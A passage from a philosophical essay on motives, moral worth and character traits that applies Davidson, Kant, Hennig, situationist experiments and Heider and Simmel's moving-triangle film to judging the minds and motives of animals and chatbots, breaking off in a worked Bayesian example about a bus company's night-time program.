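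Whichever side is right, "his wish to keep his customers caused him to charge a fair price" is a poor substitute for "he charged a fair price in order to keep his customers". Only the first is true of the flustered merchant. Someone who wants to judge the merchant's motive needs the second, which may also contain a causal claim.

### What he considered and why he acted

Part of the dispute comes from using the word "reason" both for the consideration someone acts on and for what explains the action. Suppose the merchant keeps a fixed price because he believes his customers compare what they paid, when in fact they never do. The consideration he acted on is a false claim about his customers. But only something true can explain his pricing, such as the fact that he believed the claim and set his prices accordingly.

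Frei (2016), in *Acting on a Ground*, separates what speaks in favour of an action, what motivates the agent and what explains why the agent acted. (He calls the motivating consideration the agent's "ground", but this report uses "ground" in a different sense when discussing judgements.) In the shop, the consideration in favour of the fixed price may be that higher prices would exploit the child's ignorance. The merchant is motivated by the supposed fact that customers talk. On Frei's view, the fact that this consideration motivated him explains why he kept the price fixed.

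If we treat the last two as the same, each side of the dispute seems to win easily. One philosopher notes that the merchant was thinking about his customers, not his own mind, and concludes that his reason was not a mental state and so could not be a cause in him. Another notes that only something real can explain an action, and concludes that the merchant's reason must have been his belief and desire. Both observations are correct, but they are about different things. Hieronymi (2011) complains in *Reasons for Action* that Davidson's answer has made it hard to see where the agent's own reasons belong in the explanation of an action.

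Not everyone accepts that the consideration itself is the agent's reason. In *Reasons and 'because'* (Freitag 2024), Mary says that she is going to London because John is there. She is thinking about John, but Freitag argues that her reason is her belief that he is there, which she *expresses* without describing it. He compares her with a Mary who has been to a lecture on neurophysiology and says that she is going because certain neurons fired. This second Mary is offering a theory about what caused her trip, whereas the first was giving her reason. Even on Freitag's view, we have to distinguish what Mary is thinking about from the state of mind in which she thinks it.

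The distinction doesn't settle whether motives are causes. Frei says that his account is neutral on whether acting on a consideration can be reduced to causation by mental states, and Davidson's question remains, now as a question about what it is for a consideration to motivate someone. But the distinction does reduce what an evaluative description has to contain. To judge the merchant's motive, we need to know which consideration he acted on but not which neurons were involved, just as we could rate a chess program's play without knowing how it searches. If Davidson is right, we already say something about causes when we name the consideration, but very little about the mechanism.

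### What moral worth requires

Kant says that people who help others because they enjoy spreading happiness deserve praise and encouragement, but that their actions have no true moral worth. If such a person later loses his sympathy through his own grief, but still helps because it is his duty, Kant says that his action has moral worth for the first time. By this standard, when a shopkeeper charges children fairly because he is fond of them, his action has no more moral worth than the prudent merchant's. Many readers find this hard to accept.

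Nomy Arpaly has defended a more generous view. She holds that an action has moral worth if the agent responds to the features that make it right, whether or not he thinks it is right. Her best-known example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit if he has come to see Jim as a fellow human being and acts for that reason. The fond shopkeeper also deserves credit if he acts because the child would otherwise lose her money unfairly, but not if he simply likes her face. Arpaly adds that an agent deserves more credit the deeper his concern is, which depends partly on how much it would take to stop him.

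Julia Markovits holds that an action has moral worth to the extent that the agent's reasons for doing it coincide with the reasons that make it right. In an example that the Stanford entry uses for a different purpose, Lancelot campaigns to save the rainforest only because he hopes to impress Guinevere. The campaign may well be justified, but the reasons that justify it are not his reasons for joining, so on Markovits's view his joining has no moral worth. Unlike Arpaly, she gives no weight to how the agent would have acted in other circumstances. A shopkeeper who charges a child fairly for the right reason gets full credit for that sale, even if a slightly larger profit would have tempted him to cheat her.

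Paulina Sliwa objects that people can respond to a feature that makes an action right and still do the right thing by luck. A shopkeeper moved only by a child's need for medicine might sell it to her cheaply when that is right, but he would also sell it to her when it belonged to another customer, which would be wrong. On Sliwa's view, he deserves moral credit only if he knows that what he is doing is right and does it because it is right. Huck then gets no credit for helping Jim, since he thinks he is doing wrong. This counts against her view, because most readers of the novel admire him for helping. Markovits can reply that the shopkeeper acts on a good reason when he is right to sell the medicine, and that what he would do with somebody else's medicine is relevant only to judging a different action.

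On all of these views, the price alone does not show whether the shopkeeper's act has moral worth, but they disagree about what else is required. Kant and Sliwa require the agent to have some grasp of duty or rightness, which would exclude most and perhaps all animals. Arpaly and Markovits require only that the agent act on the right considerations, so the act of an animal or a machine without moral concepts could in principle have moral worth, provided that the agent acts on considerations at all.

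### Agents that cannot be asked

The natural first step with a human shopkeeper is to ask him his motive, but a principled man and a prudent one would both tell a customer, "I would never cheat a child." The reasoning that language models write out before an answer is ambiguous in the same way if training has rewarded them for explanations that people like. A dog or a rat can't answer at all, so the observer loses the evidence on which Anscombe's account mainly relies. The animal may still have a motive, since practical knowledge might not need words and Davidson's causes certainly don't.

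An observer can still vary the circumstances, as the stranger's visit did. The observer can remove the commercial advantage and see whether the shopkeeper keeps charging a fair price, then restore it and remove something else. Supporters of both theories can use this method. Davidson would take the results as signs of what causes the conduct, and a follower of von Wright would take them as further facts about the shopkeeper's life that a motive has to fit.

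The method has a limit that better experiments would not remove. A merchant might set his prices each day to keep his customers, but have a conscience that would stop him if he were ever about to cheat someone. When the stranger comes in, the commercial motive is absent, and the merchant charges a fair price because of his conscience. An observer would be right to conclude that he cares about honesty, but wrong to conclude that he charged yesterday's child fairly out of honesty, because he did that to keep his customers. Even a complete record of how he would act in every situation might not show which motive he acted on when the child came in. For Markovits, the moral worth of the sale depends on that motive, but someone who only wants to know whether the merchant can be trusted with children's money doesn't need to know it.

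## Courage: whether a character trait causes conduct or is a pattern in it

Hurka (2006), in *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions*, distinguishes a global use of words such as "brave", which describes people and their lasting traits, from a local use, which describes particular acts, desires or feelings. A person's acts can differ from their lasting traits, since a timid person may do one brave thing and a brave person may once lose their nerve. Anyone who trusts a shopkeeper with children's money relies on his lasting character, not just on his motive for one sale.

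Suppose Marta has served on a lifeboat for six years and her neighbours call her brave. They may mean that she has often done brave things, that she would do them if danger required it, or that something in her makes her do them. Miller, in *Virtue as a Trait*, distinguishes a summary, a conditional and a dispositional view of traits. The term "dispositional" is ambiguous, because some philosophers take a disposition to be only the truth of certain if-then statements, while others take it to be a state that makes those statements true.

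### What would make "she is brave" false

In 1953 the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire argued that to call a man generous is to say that "generous" is so far the right word for the general trend of his conduct and calculations. He required long observation and actual incidents, and he thought that a dispute about someone's character must end in weighing one set of incidents against another. A single lapse does not refute the description. Buss and Craik (1983) adopt much of his view in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, and they also cite the American philosopher Richard Brandt on the point about lapses. On this account, "Marta is brave" is false if the neighbours have her record wrong and she usually found an excuse to stay ashore. If she has never met danger, "Marta is brave" and "Marta is a coward" are both false.

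The psychologists Buss and Craik made this into a research method. For them, "Mary is arrogant" means that over some period she acted arrogantly more often than the norm. They asked students to think of the most dominant people they knew and write down acts that showed their dominance. From such answers they compiled 100 acts for each of six traits, and panels of judges rated how good an example each act was. Forbidding someone to leave the room was a central example of dominance, and walking ahead of everybody else was a marginal one. Courage was not among the six, but the method would make Marta's courage depend on the comparison group. She might be brave by the standards of her village but unremarkable among lifeboat crews.

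Counting acts separately for each trait can also give an odd result. Judging by 100 students' reports of which of the acts they had done, people who do many dominant acts may be no less likely to do many submissive ones, though Buss and Craik allow that some students may simply have tended to answer yes. If the same is true of courage and cowardice, one person could be above the norm for both. Hampshire would reach a verdict on her by weighing the incidents, which two separate tallies would not provide. Angleitner and Demtröder (1988) found in *Acts and dispositions*, a German replication, that many acts were highly typical of more than one trait. Putting to sea in a gale could likewise be a good example of both courage and recklessness.

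If-then statements are central to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He wrote that to call a lump of sugar soluble is to say that it would dissolve if submerged, which can be true even if nobody ever puts it in water. On this account, Marta may be brave even if she has never met danger. She may also lack courage despite a perfect record, if she would have stayed ashore in any storm slightly worse than those she faced. Ryle held that having a disposition means being liable to enter a state, or to change in some way, when a condition is met, and he denied that it means being in a particular state.

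Courage has no single characteristic response in the way that solubility has dissolving. In *Virtue*, von Wright gives this as a reason to deny that virtues are dispositions. A man allergic to horses sneezes whenever he comes near one, but there is no act that a brave man performs whenever he meets danger. Ryle had already allowed for dispositions that show themselves in endlessly varied ways. *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions* (Alvarez 2015) recounts his point that Jane Austen had to show her heroine's pride in a thousand different situations, because no standard reaction would have captured it. This partly answers von Wright, but it gives no rule for deciding which reactions belong together.

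The Australian philosopher David Armstrong thought that a thing with a disposition must also be in some non-dispositional state that is responsible for its behaviour, just as a glass is brittle because of how its molecules are bonded. Brandt took traits of character to be lasting wants and aversions. If courage is such an inner state, "Marta is brave" is false when she lacks that state, even if she would always act as a brave person does. Von Wright hesitates to call people brave when their astonishing fearlessness in battle comes from not grasping the danger. They lack the fear that, on his account of virtue, a brave person has learned to master.

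Alston, in *Traits, Consistency and Conceptual Alternatives for Personality Theory*, takes a position between Ryle's and Armstrong's. He thinks that someone who attributes a disposition to a thing claims that there is a regularity and that something fairly stable in the thing is responsible for it, without specifying what. Marta's neighbours would then be committed to the claim that something about her accounts for her conduct, but not to any theory of what it is. Alvarez doubts even this commitment. Philosophers still dispute whether every disposition has an underlying basis, and she takes this as a sign that people who attribute dispositions are not implicitly talking about one.

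### Truman's order and the nature of an act

Many philosophers think of virtue as something inside a person. Rosalind Hursthouse calls a virtue a character trait that a human being needs to flourish or live well. Christine Swanton speaks of "fine inner states" and treats each virtue as a good trait, a "disposition to respond" to particular things in a particular way. Hennig, in *On What a Virtue Is*, quotes both as examples of the common assumption that virtues are traits that cause people to do good things. He thinks the assumption is wrong and that neither Aristotle nor Anscombe shared it.

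Hennig traces Anscombe's interest in virtue to her views on killing in war. In August 1945 President Truman ordered the use of the atomic bomb against Japan, which he said was to end the war and save lives. Anscombe opposed Oxford's decision in 1956 to give him an honorary degree. She held that Truman had killed innocent people as a means to his end, and that no motive or consequence could make such an act good. She was not a pacifist, and she accepted that an attack on a military target is not necessarily wicked just because civilians also die in it. She thought her Oxford colleagues' moral philosophy did not allow that an act could be bad in itself, whatever the agent hoped to achieve.

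Hennig proposes that the nature of an act "in itself" is the general type to which the act belongs. It cannot be a core that remains once we remove motives and consequences, because without Truman's intentions only a moving hand is left, and the ink on the paper is already a consequence of the movement. Truman's act was a killing of innocent people, a type of act that includes their deaths but not the end of a war. Types of act also have typical motives, since someone could make the same movements as a courageous person, with the same results, and not act courageously. To say what courageous action is, we have to describe a kind of agent who does certain things from certain kinds of motive, and for Hennig this is the same as describing the virtue.

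But Truman's act belonged to many types. It was also an attempt to end a war, and a defender of Truman would say that this was its nature. Hennig explains what sort of thing an act's nature is, but not how to decide which of the act's types is its nature, so someone who disagreed with Anscombe about Truman could accept everything Hennig says about types.

In Harris Rackham's translation, Aristotle defines virtue as a settled disposition "determining the choice of actions". Hennig says that the Greek contains nothing about determining, and he translates the phrase as "a habit of choosing". A habit of forgetting things consists in the forgetting and does not cause it. Aristotle also describes virtue as that "from which" a man is good. Hennig connects this with a passage in the *Categories* where a courageous person is called courageous "from" courage, meaning only that the word "courageous"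 derives from the word "courage".

Hennig says that literacy makes a person able to read in the way that redness makes a ball red. The redness does not act on the ball, and being literate consists in being able to read and write. He extends the comparison to the virtues. Courage would then be what brave acts and their agent have in common when they are of the right kind, rather than an *efficient cause* of those acts, Aristotle's term for what brings something about.

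The comparison shows that courage does not cause Marta to be brave, but courage might still cause other things, just as a ball's redness may well lead a child to pick it out of a box. Hennig can reply that going out in a storm is part of what courage consists in, not a further effect of it. He also argues that justice cannot be an inner state of one person, because we can describe a just person only by describing a community of people who deal justly with one another. He thinks the other virtues are similar. This doesn't follow, since the shape that opens a lock is in the key even though nobody can explain what a key is without mentioning locks.

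The disagreement with Swanton may also be smaller than it looks, because a "disposition to respond" could be a disposition in Ryle's sense, which is not an inner cause either. The phrase "inner states" separates her from Hennig, but a description of what brave people do and why doesn't show whether a single state underlies all of it.

### "Because he is brave"

If a trait is a pattern in conduct, "he did it because he is brave" seems to explain nothing. Buss and Craik accept this. They hold that "she issued the command because she is dominant" is no explanation, since her dominance is a summary of such commands. Something else, perhaps genetics or her social role, has to explain both the command and the pattern.

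People learn more from such remarks than this allows. In *Two Senses of “Why”*, Fileva takes an example from Dostoyevsky's *The Idiot*, in which Prince Myshkin makes Keller the best man at his wedding, although Keller has written a libellous article about him. Someone who asks why will hear that Myshkin is very forgiving. This answer rules out the possibility that he is afraid of Keller or setting a trap, and the listener also learns what to expect when the next person wrongs him.

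Alvarez distinguishes acting out of a trait from acting because one has it. If John joined the tennis club *out of ambition*, he joined to get ahead, though he may never have acted that way before. If he joined *because he is ambitious*, he also tends to be moved by such aims. Similarly, "Marta went out because she is brave" describes both how she faced the danger last night and how she usually faces danger. Ryle missed this difference. He treated acting from vanity as an instance of being vain, which would make it impossible to act from vanity only once.

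On Ryle's account, explaining Marta's conduct by her courage doesn't name a cause. When a stone breaks a window, the stone's blow causes the break. The brittleness of the glass explains the break in another sense, because brittle glass is glass that breaks when struck. In Marta's case, the alarm corresponds to the stone's blow, and calling her courageous describes how she generally responds to alarms. That description is enough for a skipper choosing a crew, but a trainer who wants to make timid recruits braver needs to know the causes, which Buss and Craik set aside for separate study.

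### A run of lucky acts

Suppose sixty recruits each decide by mood whether to go out, and each goes half the time. The chance that a given recruit goes out five times running is 1 in 32, so about two of the sixty will do so. If we judge courage only by counting those five nights, both are as brave as anyone could be. Hampshire's "so far" makes the claim more modest, but it doesn't distinguish them from someone whose courage is steady. An account based on what they would do does, because each has an even chance of staying home next time.

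Another recruit goes out on every call because he has no idea that the harbour mouth is dangerous. If he never found out, even a longer record would not distinguish him from a brave recruit. The natural reply is that his trips do not count as brave acts, since an act is brave only if the agent recognises the danger and faces it for the sake of something. Alvarez similarly claims that a person is generous only if generosity has moved them to act often enough, and that this is part of what it is to be generous, not just how we find out. Hennig also includes motives in his types of act.

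So a pattern account can exclude lucky acts if it counts acts together with their motives. But if Davidson was right about the shopkeeper, acting from a motive already involves causes, so the pattern account avoids only the further claim that a trait causes the acts.

### Cheating children and hurried seminarians

In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested the common assumption that someone who is honest or brave in one setting will be so in others. They gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when it seemed that nobody would find out, for instance by changing their answers as they marked their own tests or by keeping coins that were part of a puzzle. The average correlation between one kind of test and another was about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A child's result on one test therefore accounted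 for only about 5 per cent of the variation on another (0.23 squared). Children behaved much more consistently when they met nearly the same temptation again.

A low correlation between single acts is compatible with stable differences in the long run. If *k* tests have an average correlation *r* with one another, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of their total:

reliability = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

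With ten tests and an *r* of 0.23, the result is 2.3 divided by 3.07, or about 0.75, so two different sets of ten such tests would put the children in a fairly similar order. The effect is stronger in Buss and Craik's students. The average correlation between pairs of the 100 dominant acts was only 0.14, but the total had a reliability of 0.94. These were the students' own reports, though, and a habit of answering yes would raise both figures.

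The formula preserves traits as trends in behavior, but those trends are not necessarily virtues. A child who cheats at three of every ten opportunities differs reliably from one who cheats at six, but few people would call either child honest.

In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson published an experiment with forty students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk and then walked to another building to give it, passing a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Some help was offered by 63 per cent of the students who believed they had time to spare, 45 per cent of those who thought they were just on time, and 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. Half of the students were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no statistically significant difference to whether they helped.

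The philosopher Gilbert Harman concluded from studies like these that people explain conduct by character when they should look to the situation, and that there may be no character traits of the ordinary kind. John Doris argued that most people lack the broad, dependable traits that virtue ethics describes, though they may have narrow ones. On his view, Marta might be dependably brave in rough seas but not elsewhere.

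The seminary experiment supports these conclusions less directly than Hartshorne and May's tests do. Darley and Batson observed each student only once, so they could not tell whether any student behaved consistently. Hurry might make everyone less helpful without changing who helps most. The late students also had someone waiting for them, and Darley and Batson suggested that some of them were torn, not callous.

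Joel Kupperman, in *The Indispensability of Character*, replies that Harman picked "a soft target", an overly simple view of character from one strain of everyday psychology. Rachana Kamtekar, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, argues that a virtuous character is one whose motives support each other instead of conflicting, which is an achievement of practical reason. Traditional virtue ethics explains inconsistent conduct by obstacles to that achievement, not by an absence of traits. A seminarian who is late for his talk may care about both the man in the doorway and the people expecting him, without having worked out which matters more.

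Defenders of traits can use this reply to excuse too much. In *Character and Consistency*, Doris describes a friendly person whose shyness always hides his friendliness. He does not act in a friendly way when he has the chance, but people still say that he is nice and only a little shy. Doris sets the case aside because he is interested in evidence, not definitions. Hurry might hide compassion just as shyness hides friendliness. But if a defender can suggest a new obstacle after every failure, no conduct will count against a trait. Each suggested obstacle needs its own test, such as whether the same student stops when nobody is waiting for him.

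The experiments also help less in deciding between the three accounts than the dispute might suggest. Alston examined an earlier attack on traits by the psychologist Walter Mischel and found that most of the arguments were about how broad traits are. Being honest when marking one's own test is still a disposition, though a narrow one. Buss and Craik can likewise record the range of settings as well as the number of acts, which distinguishes someone who is dominant only at home from someone who is dominant everywhere. The findings are stronger evidence against the idea of a single inner state that produces honest or brave conduct wherever it is called for.

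Hennig claims in a footnote that objections like Doris's are not enough to dismiss his distinction between virtuous actions and other behaviour. Aristotle describes "the" courageous person as a paradigm, not what courageous people do on average, so an experiment that finds few such people does not show that he described courage wrongly. That seems right, but it does not show that Marta fits the description. If most people behave like the hurried seminarians, Hennig's account will still be correct about what courage is, but "she is brave" will seldom be true.

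### Judging an agent whose make-up is unknown

An observer can apply the summary account to anything whose acts she can watch and classify, but acts of courage are hard to classify. A bomb-disposal robot may have approached a hundred devices without turning back, but those approaches were brave only if it recognised a danger to itself and, on von Wright's view, also had fear to master. A dog that trembles at the door of a burning barn and then goes in gives an observer more evidence for calling the act brave. Even when the classification is secure, the summary covers only past acts.

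The if-then account suits an unfamiliar agent better. An observer can increase the danger, remove the reward, and see what changes, without examining the agent's internal workings. She can also make claims about situations that have not arisen, which a tally alone does not justify. But those claims go beyond everything she has observed, and she has to accept that an agent built to imitate courage in every possible situation would actually be brave. Someone who rejects that conclusion needs the inner-state account, and can't apply it until she knows what the state is and how to detect it in something that is not human.

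Hennig's account doesn't depend on the agent's inner workings either, but it does depend on what kind of being the agent is. He holds that a virtue is part of a good human life in one of its possible forms, and he remarks that being honest to a cat is not the same as being honest to one's partner. We can imagine a description of a good life for a dog that includes courage, but it is much less clear what such a description would include for a robot.

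Alston's distinction between two groups of words also limits what conduct can show about unfamiliar agents. It is a contradiction to say that someone is very cooperative but rarely complies with reasonable requests. But someone can have a strong need for close relationships and rarely do anything to foster them, because fear of rejection may hold her back. Alston puts values with needs, among the words that get their meaning from a theory of how desires and beliefs together produce action. If he is right, a long enough record could show that an accounting program is dependable about reporting errors, but whether it values honesty would still depend on whether that theory is true of the program.

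## Moving triangles: attributions that conduct causes but does not support

The psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes at Smith College by cutting shapes out of cardboard and moving them a little between exposures. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes like a door. The large triangle repeatedly bumps into the small one, which slides backwards. The disc goes into the rectangle, and the large triangle follows it from corner to corner. Later the disc and the small triangle leave the screen together, and the large triangle breaks the rectangle apart. Cardboard has no motives, so if viewers attribute motives to the shapes, something else must cause them to do so.

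### What the viewers wrote

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. They told another 36 to interpret the movements as actions of persons and to answer questions such as "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" They gave the remaining 44 the same instruction about persons, but played the film backwards and asked fewer questions.

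Of the 34 students who were given no hint, 33 described animate beings. Most wrote about people, and two about birds. In a typical story, a man has planned to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight. The other student described triangles entering and leaving a rectangle, but by the end she was calling the large triangle "he".

Of the 36 people who answered questions about character, 35 called the large triangle something like aggressive, mean or bad-tempered. Seventeen used words like "brave" or "defiant" for the small triangle, while four saw some cowardice in it. Heider and Simmel suggest that those four attributed its retreat to fear and the others attributed it to the triangle's size.

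These 36 students knew they were supposed to see persons, so their answers don't show that people credit shapes with a character unprompted. The 33 out of 34 in the unprompted group are better evidence that people readily describe moving shapes as agents, but people can describe them this way without believing it. One student in that group wrote "Lovers in the two-dimensional world, no doubt", which sounds like a joke by someone who knew she was looking at shapes.

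Heider and Simmel said they were studying how viewers' descriptions depended on what was on the screen, not whether the descriptions were correct. When one shape touches another and stops, and the second moves off along the same line, viewers see the first hit the second. If the film runs backwards, the small triangle appears to hit the large one. Viewers also see the shapes pushing the door, never the door pushing the shapes, because the door moves only when a shape is touching it. When two shapes move one behind the other, whether viewers see the front one leading or the back one chasing depends on the rest of the story. Similarly, we see a dog running behind a rabbit through high grass as chasing it, but a small rabbit running behind a big one as following it.

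### From ELIZA to chatbots with names

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published a description of ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and fitted the result into a ready-made reply, often a question. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after she exchanged a few messages with it.

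In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) define the *ELIZA effect* as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. Because the definition includes the mistake, anyone who dismisses an attribution as an ELIZA effect is assuming that it is unjustified, and needs a separate argument to show it. Freire and colleagues grant that not every psychological attribution to an artificial system has to be wrong.

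Researchers have since looked for the features of a chatbot's text that have this effect. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, asked 123 people in South Korea to read 99 passages by the language model Claude 3 Opus and rate how conscious each one made it seem. Three researchers had scored every passage for eight features. The features predicted the ratings of 82 participants. Of these, 39 gave higher ratings to passages in which the model reflected on itself, and 35 to passages in which it expressed emotions. Passages that relied heavily on knowledge tended to get lower ratings. But the researchers didn't vary one feature while keeping the rest fixed, so the ratings may have depended on something else that tends to accompany talk of feelings.

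Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, did change the chatbot. They had 2,400 people in six countries talk to versions of GPT-4o, and told them that it was a language model. Some versions had a human name, used emojis and varied their response speed, and some had instructions to be warm and ask friendly questions. On a five-point scale, people rated the version with both sets of features 0.39 points more humanlike than the version with neither. Seven of ten ratings rose, but those for intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly. Within individual countries, the effect on the humanlike rating was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

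This makes the participants look less gullible than one might expect. A chatbot that uses slang and pauses before answering is more humanlike in its manner, so people are right to rate it as more humanlike. Rating it as more conscious because of an emoji would have been much harder to defend. Still, in an earlier study by the same team, 75 per cent of 1,100 people rated a chatbot as conscious after about four minutes, although its instructions kept it from claiming human characteristics. When asked in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness. Participants wrote far more about the flow of the conversation and the speed of the replies, so it is hard to know what many of them meant by the rating.

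People also draw conclusions about character from a chatbot's tone. In *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), people who read a transcript of an agreeable chatbot rated it as more agreeable than a less agreeable one, and also as more conscientious (5.5 against 4.33 on average) and more emotionally stable (5.39 against 3.33). Unless the agreeable chatbot also worked more carefully, these readers were inferring its diligence from its friendliness.

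Some differences in attribution may come from the observer. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, had language models play users with various personalities. Simulated users given an anxious attachment style attributed more of a mind to the assistant, whereas the assistant's own social style made hardly any difference. Because the users were also programs, these results are at most suggestive about people.

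### When a cause undermines a judgement

Suppose an experiment shows that people call a chatbot caring because it uses warm words. This wouldn't show that the chatbot isn't caring. Someone looking at a tree believes it is there because light from it reached her eyes. A psychologist could describe that whole process without giving her any reason to doubt that the tree is there. If having a cause discredited a belief, it would also discredit the psychologist's beliefs about the process.

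The explanation does not undermine her belief, because the tree is part of the explanation. If there had been only grass in that spot, she would not have believed there was a tree. A man who believes there is a tree outside because a hypnotist told him so would believe it whether or not a tree was there, so his belief gives nobody a reason to expect one. There might still be a tree there, so a judgement's origin can leave it unsupported without making it false.

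A causal account therefore undermines a judgement when the observer, using the same method, would have judged the same had the claim been false. The method matters because of cases like one described by Robert Nozick, in which a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her that he was fine, so she would have believed the same thing. There is still nothing wrong with her evidence, since she can see him. The relevant question is what she would have believed if he had been ill and she had looked at him.

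How much a look supports the belief that a tree is there also depends on what would have been there instead. In a park, the alternative is usually grass. On a film set, it may be a painted copy of a tree, so the same look supports the belief much less.

Some psychologists trace the attribution of minds to a general bias. Freire and colleagues describe Justin Barrett's proposal that people detect agents too readily because mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator is less harmful than missing a real predator. If Barrett is right, the impression that something is an agent is often wrong, and so is weaker evidence than it seems. But this tendency would not have helped our ancestors if it had produced that impression just as often when predators were absent as when they were present. So the theory does not put all such impressions in the same class as the hypnotist's tree.

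### The burning cat and Hitler's depravity

Gilbert Harman, who also doubted that people have ordinary character traits, raised a similar problem for moral judgements in general. In *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of his 1977 book *The Nature of Morality*, he asks the reader to imagine coming round a corner and seeing children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. The reader would see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman compares this with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Both judgements are immediate and depend on what the observer already believes.

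Harman argues that the two thoughts differ in what explains them. A good explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton, which caused the trail he saw. If his training and expectations explained his thought equally well by themselves, the thought would not be evidence of a proton. To explain your thought about the cat, we need the children, the petrol, the cat and your moral sensibility. We don't seem to need also to assume that what the children are doing really is wrong. So your judgement appears to be evidence about you and not about any moral fact.

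Harman considers the reply that the children may have burned the cat *because* doing so was wrong. He answers that their belief that it was wrong would explain what they did, whether or not the belief was true. He adds that moral principles do not seem to have even the indirect support that mathematics has. Nobody can see the number 12, but physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe.

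Harman pointed out that we can have evidence for claims about the average American, although they never explain what we observe about a particular American. He thought that moral facts might likewise reduce to less puzzling facts, so he did not conclude that nothing is morally wrong.

Nicholas Sturgeon, one of the Cornell realists, replied to Harman in "Moral Explanations". A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out his test. If a moral fact is irrelevant to explaining a judgement, people would have made the same judgement without it. But to imagine Hitler without his moral depravity, we have to imagine him without the racism, paranoia and self-aggrandisement that led to his orders. He would then not have ordered the extermination of the Jews, and we would probably not have thought him depraved. Sturgeon makes the same argument about slavery, saying that the movement against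 it would have grown more slowly if it had been less bad.

The same test applies to the children. If they had not been doing wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as petting the cat, as Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* puts it, and nobody would have condemned them. Sturgeon allows that some observers fail the test. A man who hates children and thinks that any child having fun must be up to no good would have condemned them for petting the cat too, so the wrongness of what they did does not help explain his judgement.

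Harman could ask for a different comparison, in which the children, the petrol and the cat's pain are exactly as they were and only the wrongness is missing. We would still judge that the children were doing wrong. Sturgeon grants this, but replies that the physicist would also still think "proton" when he saw a trail, even if his background theory were so badly mistaken that such trails had nothing to do with protons. Both judgements therefore fail the test under this comparison, though both pass it under the first.

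Critics also raise what lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare call the exclusion argument. Charles believes that Alice is good because she kept her word when it was hard. If her keeping her word already explains his belief, there is nothing left for her goodness to explain. This is a problem for anyone who treats goodness as an additional cause, but less of a problem if keeping her word is the *ground* of the judgement, because the ground is then among the causes of Charles's belief, and he would not have formed the belief without it. A sceptic can still ask why keeping one's word should count as good at all. Sturgeon relies on moral assumptions, for instance that only a depraved person would order the extermination of millions, and he thinks that physicists rely on background theory in the same way.

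Elizabeth Tropman offers a different kind of reply, in a tradition that treats such sceptical challenges as ill-conceived. Tilley (2020) criticises her reply and notes that Harman's version of the challenge is still widely influential.

### The test on cardboard and on a chatbot

Viewers described the large triangle as wanting to hurt the small one, even though this was false. Heider and Simmel moved the shapes by hand, so no wish of the triangle's influenced where it went. Hitler's case is different, because without his depravity he would not have given the orders we judge him by.

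The viewers' descriptions still depended on how the shapes moved. When Heider and Simmel ran the film backwards, 42 of the 44 students again described human actions, but their stories varied much more, and in some of them the large triangle was timid or a coward. So "the large triangle is the bully in this story" passes the test as a claim about the film, much like the claim that a character in a novel is cruel, because the viewers had seen what makes it true. It fails as a claim about what a piece of cardboard wants. Observers' judgements can follow conduct very closely without depending at all on the motive they read into it.

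The claim that a chatbot's reply was warm is easy to justify. If a developer changes the instructions so that the wording becomes cold, readers will notice. The claim "it cares about me" is more doubtful, because an instruction to write warmly could produce the same words whether or not the system cares about anyone.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) proposes a "Reverse Mirror Test" for attributions of consciousness. Researchers would vary the outward signs of a mind independently of the relevant facts about the system, and see whether people's judgements follow the signs or the facts. The signs are fairly easy to vary with a few lines of instructions. To vary the facts, researchers would need two systems that they already knew to differ in whether they were conscious, or in whether they cared. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that nobody can currently settle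 whether AI systems are conscious, while researchers can study the causes of people's impressions.

An experiment that varies only the outward signs of a trait cannot show that people are insensitive to the trait itself. A thermometer in direct sun reads too high, but its reading still falls on a cold day. If an emoji makes users more likely to think that a chatbot cares, their judgement is biased, but that judgement might still respond to real care if the chatbot had any. The triangles are an easier case because we know how the cardboard moved.

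Undermining arguments also apply to denials. Comșa points out that developers usually train models how to answer "Are you conscious?", so a firm "no" probably reflects the training. If a model would have said "no" whether or not it was conscious, its answer is no better evidence than a trained "yes".

### A warm reply and a missed target

An invented case shows how to put numbers on this. A bus company runs a program that answers passengers at night, and rates it by how many conversations it closes per hour. Ines misses the last bus and writes to the program. It replies that it is so sorry and that this sounds miserable. It then spends forty minutes contacting hostels for her, finds her a bed, and misses its target for the hour. Ines wonders whether the program is kind, meaning that concern for passengers guides what it does. Before that night, she would have put the probability at 0.2.

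The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. To take account of an observation, Ines multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

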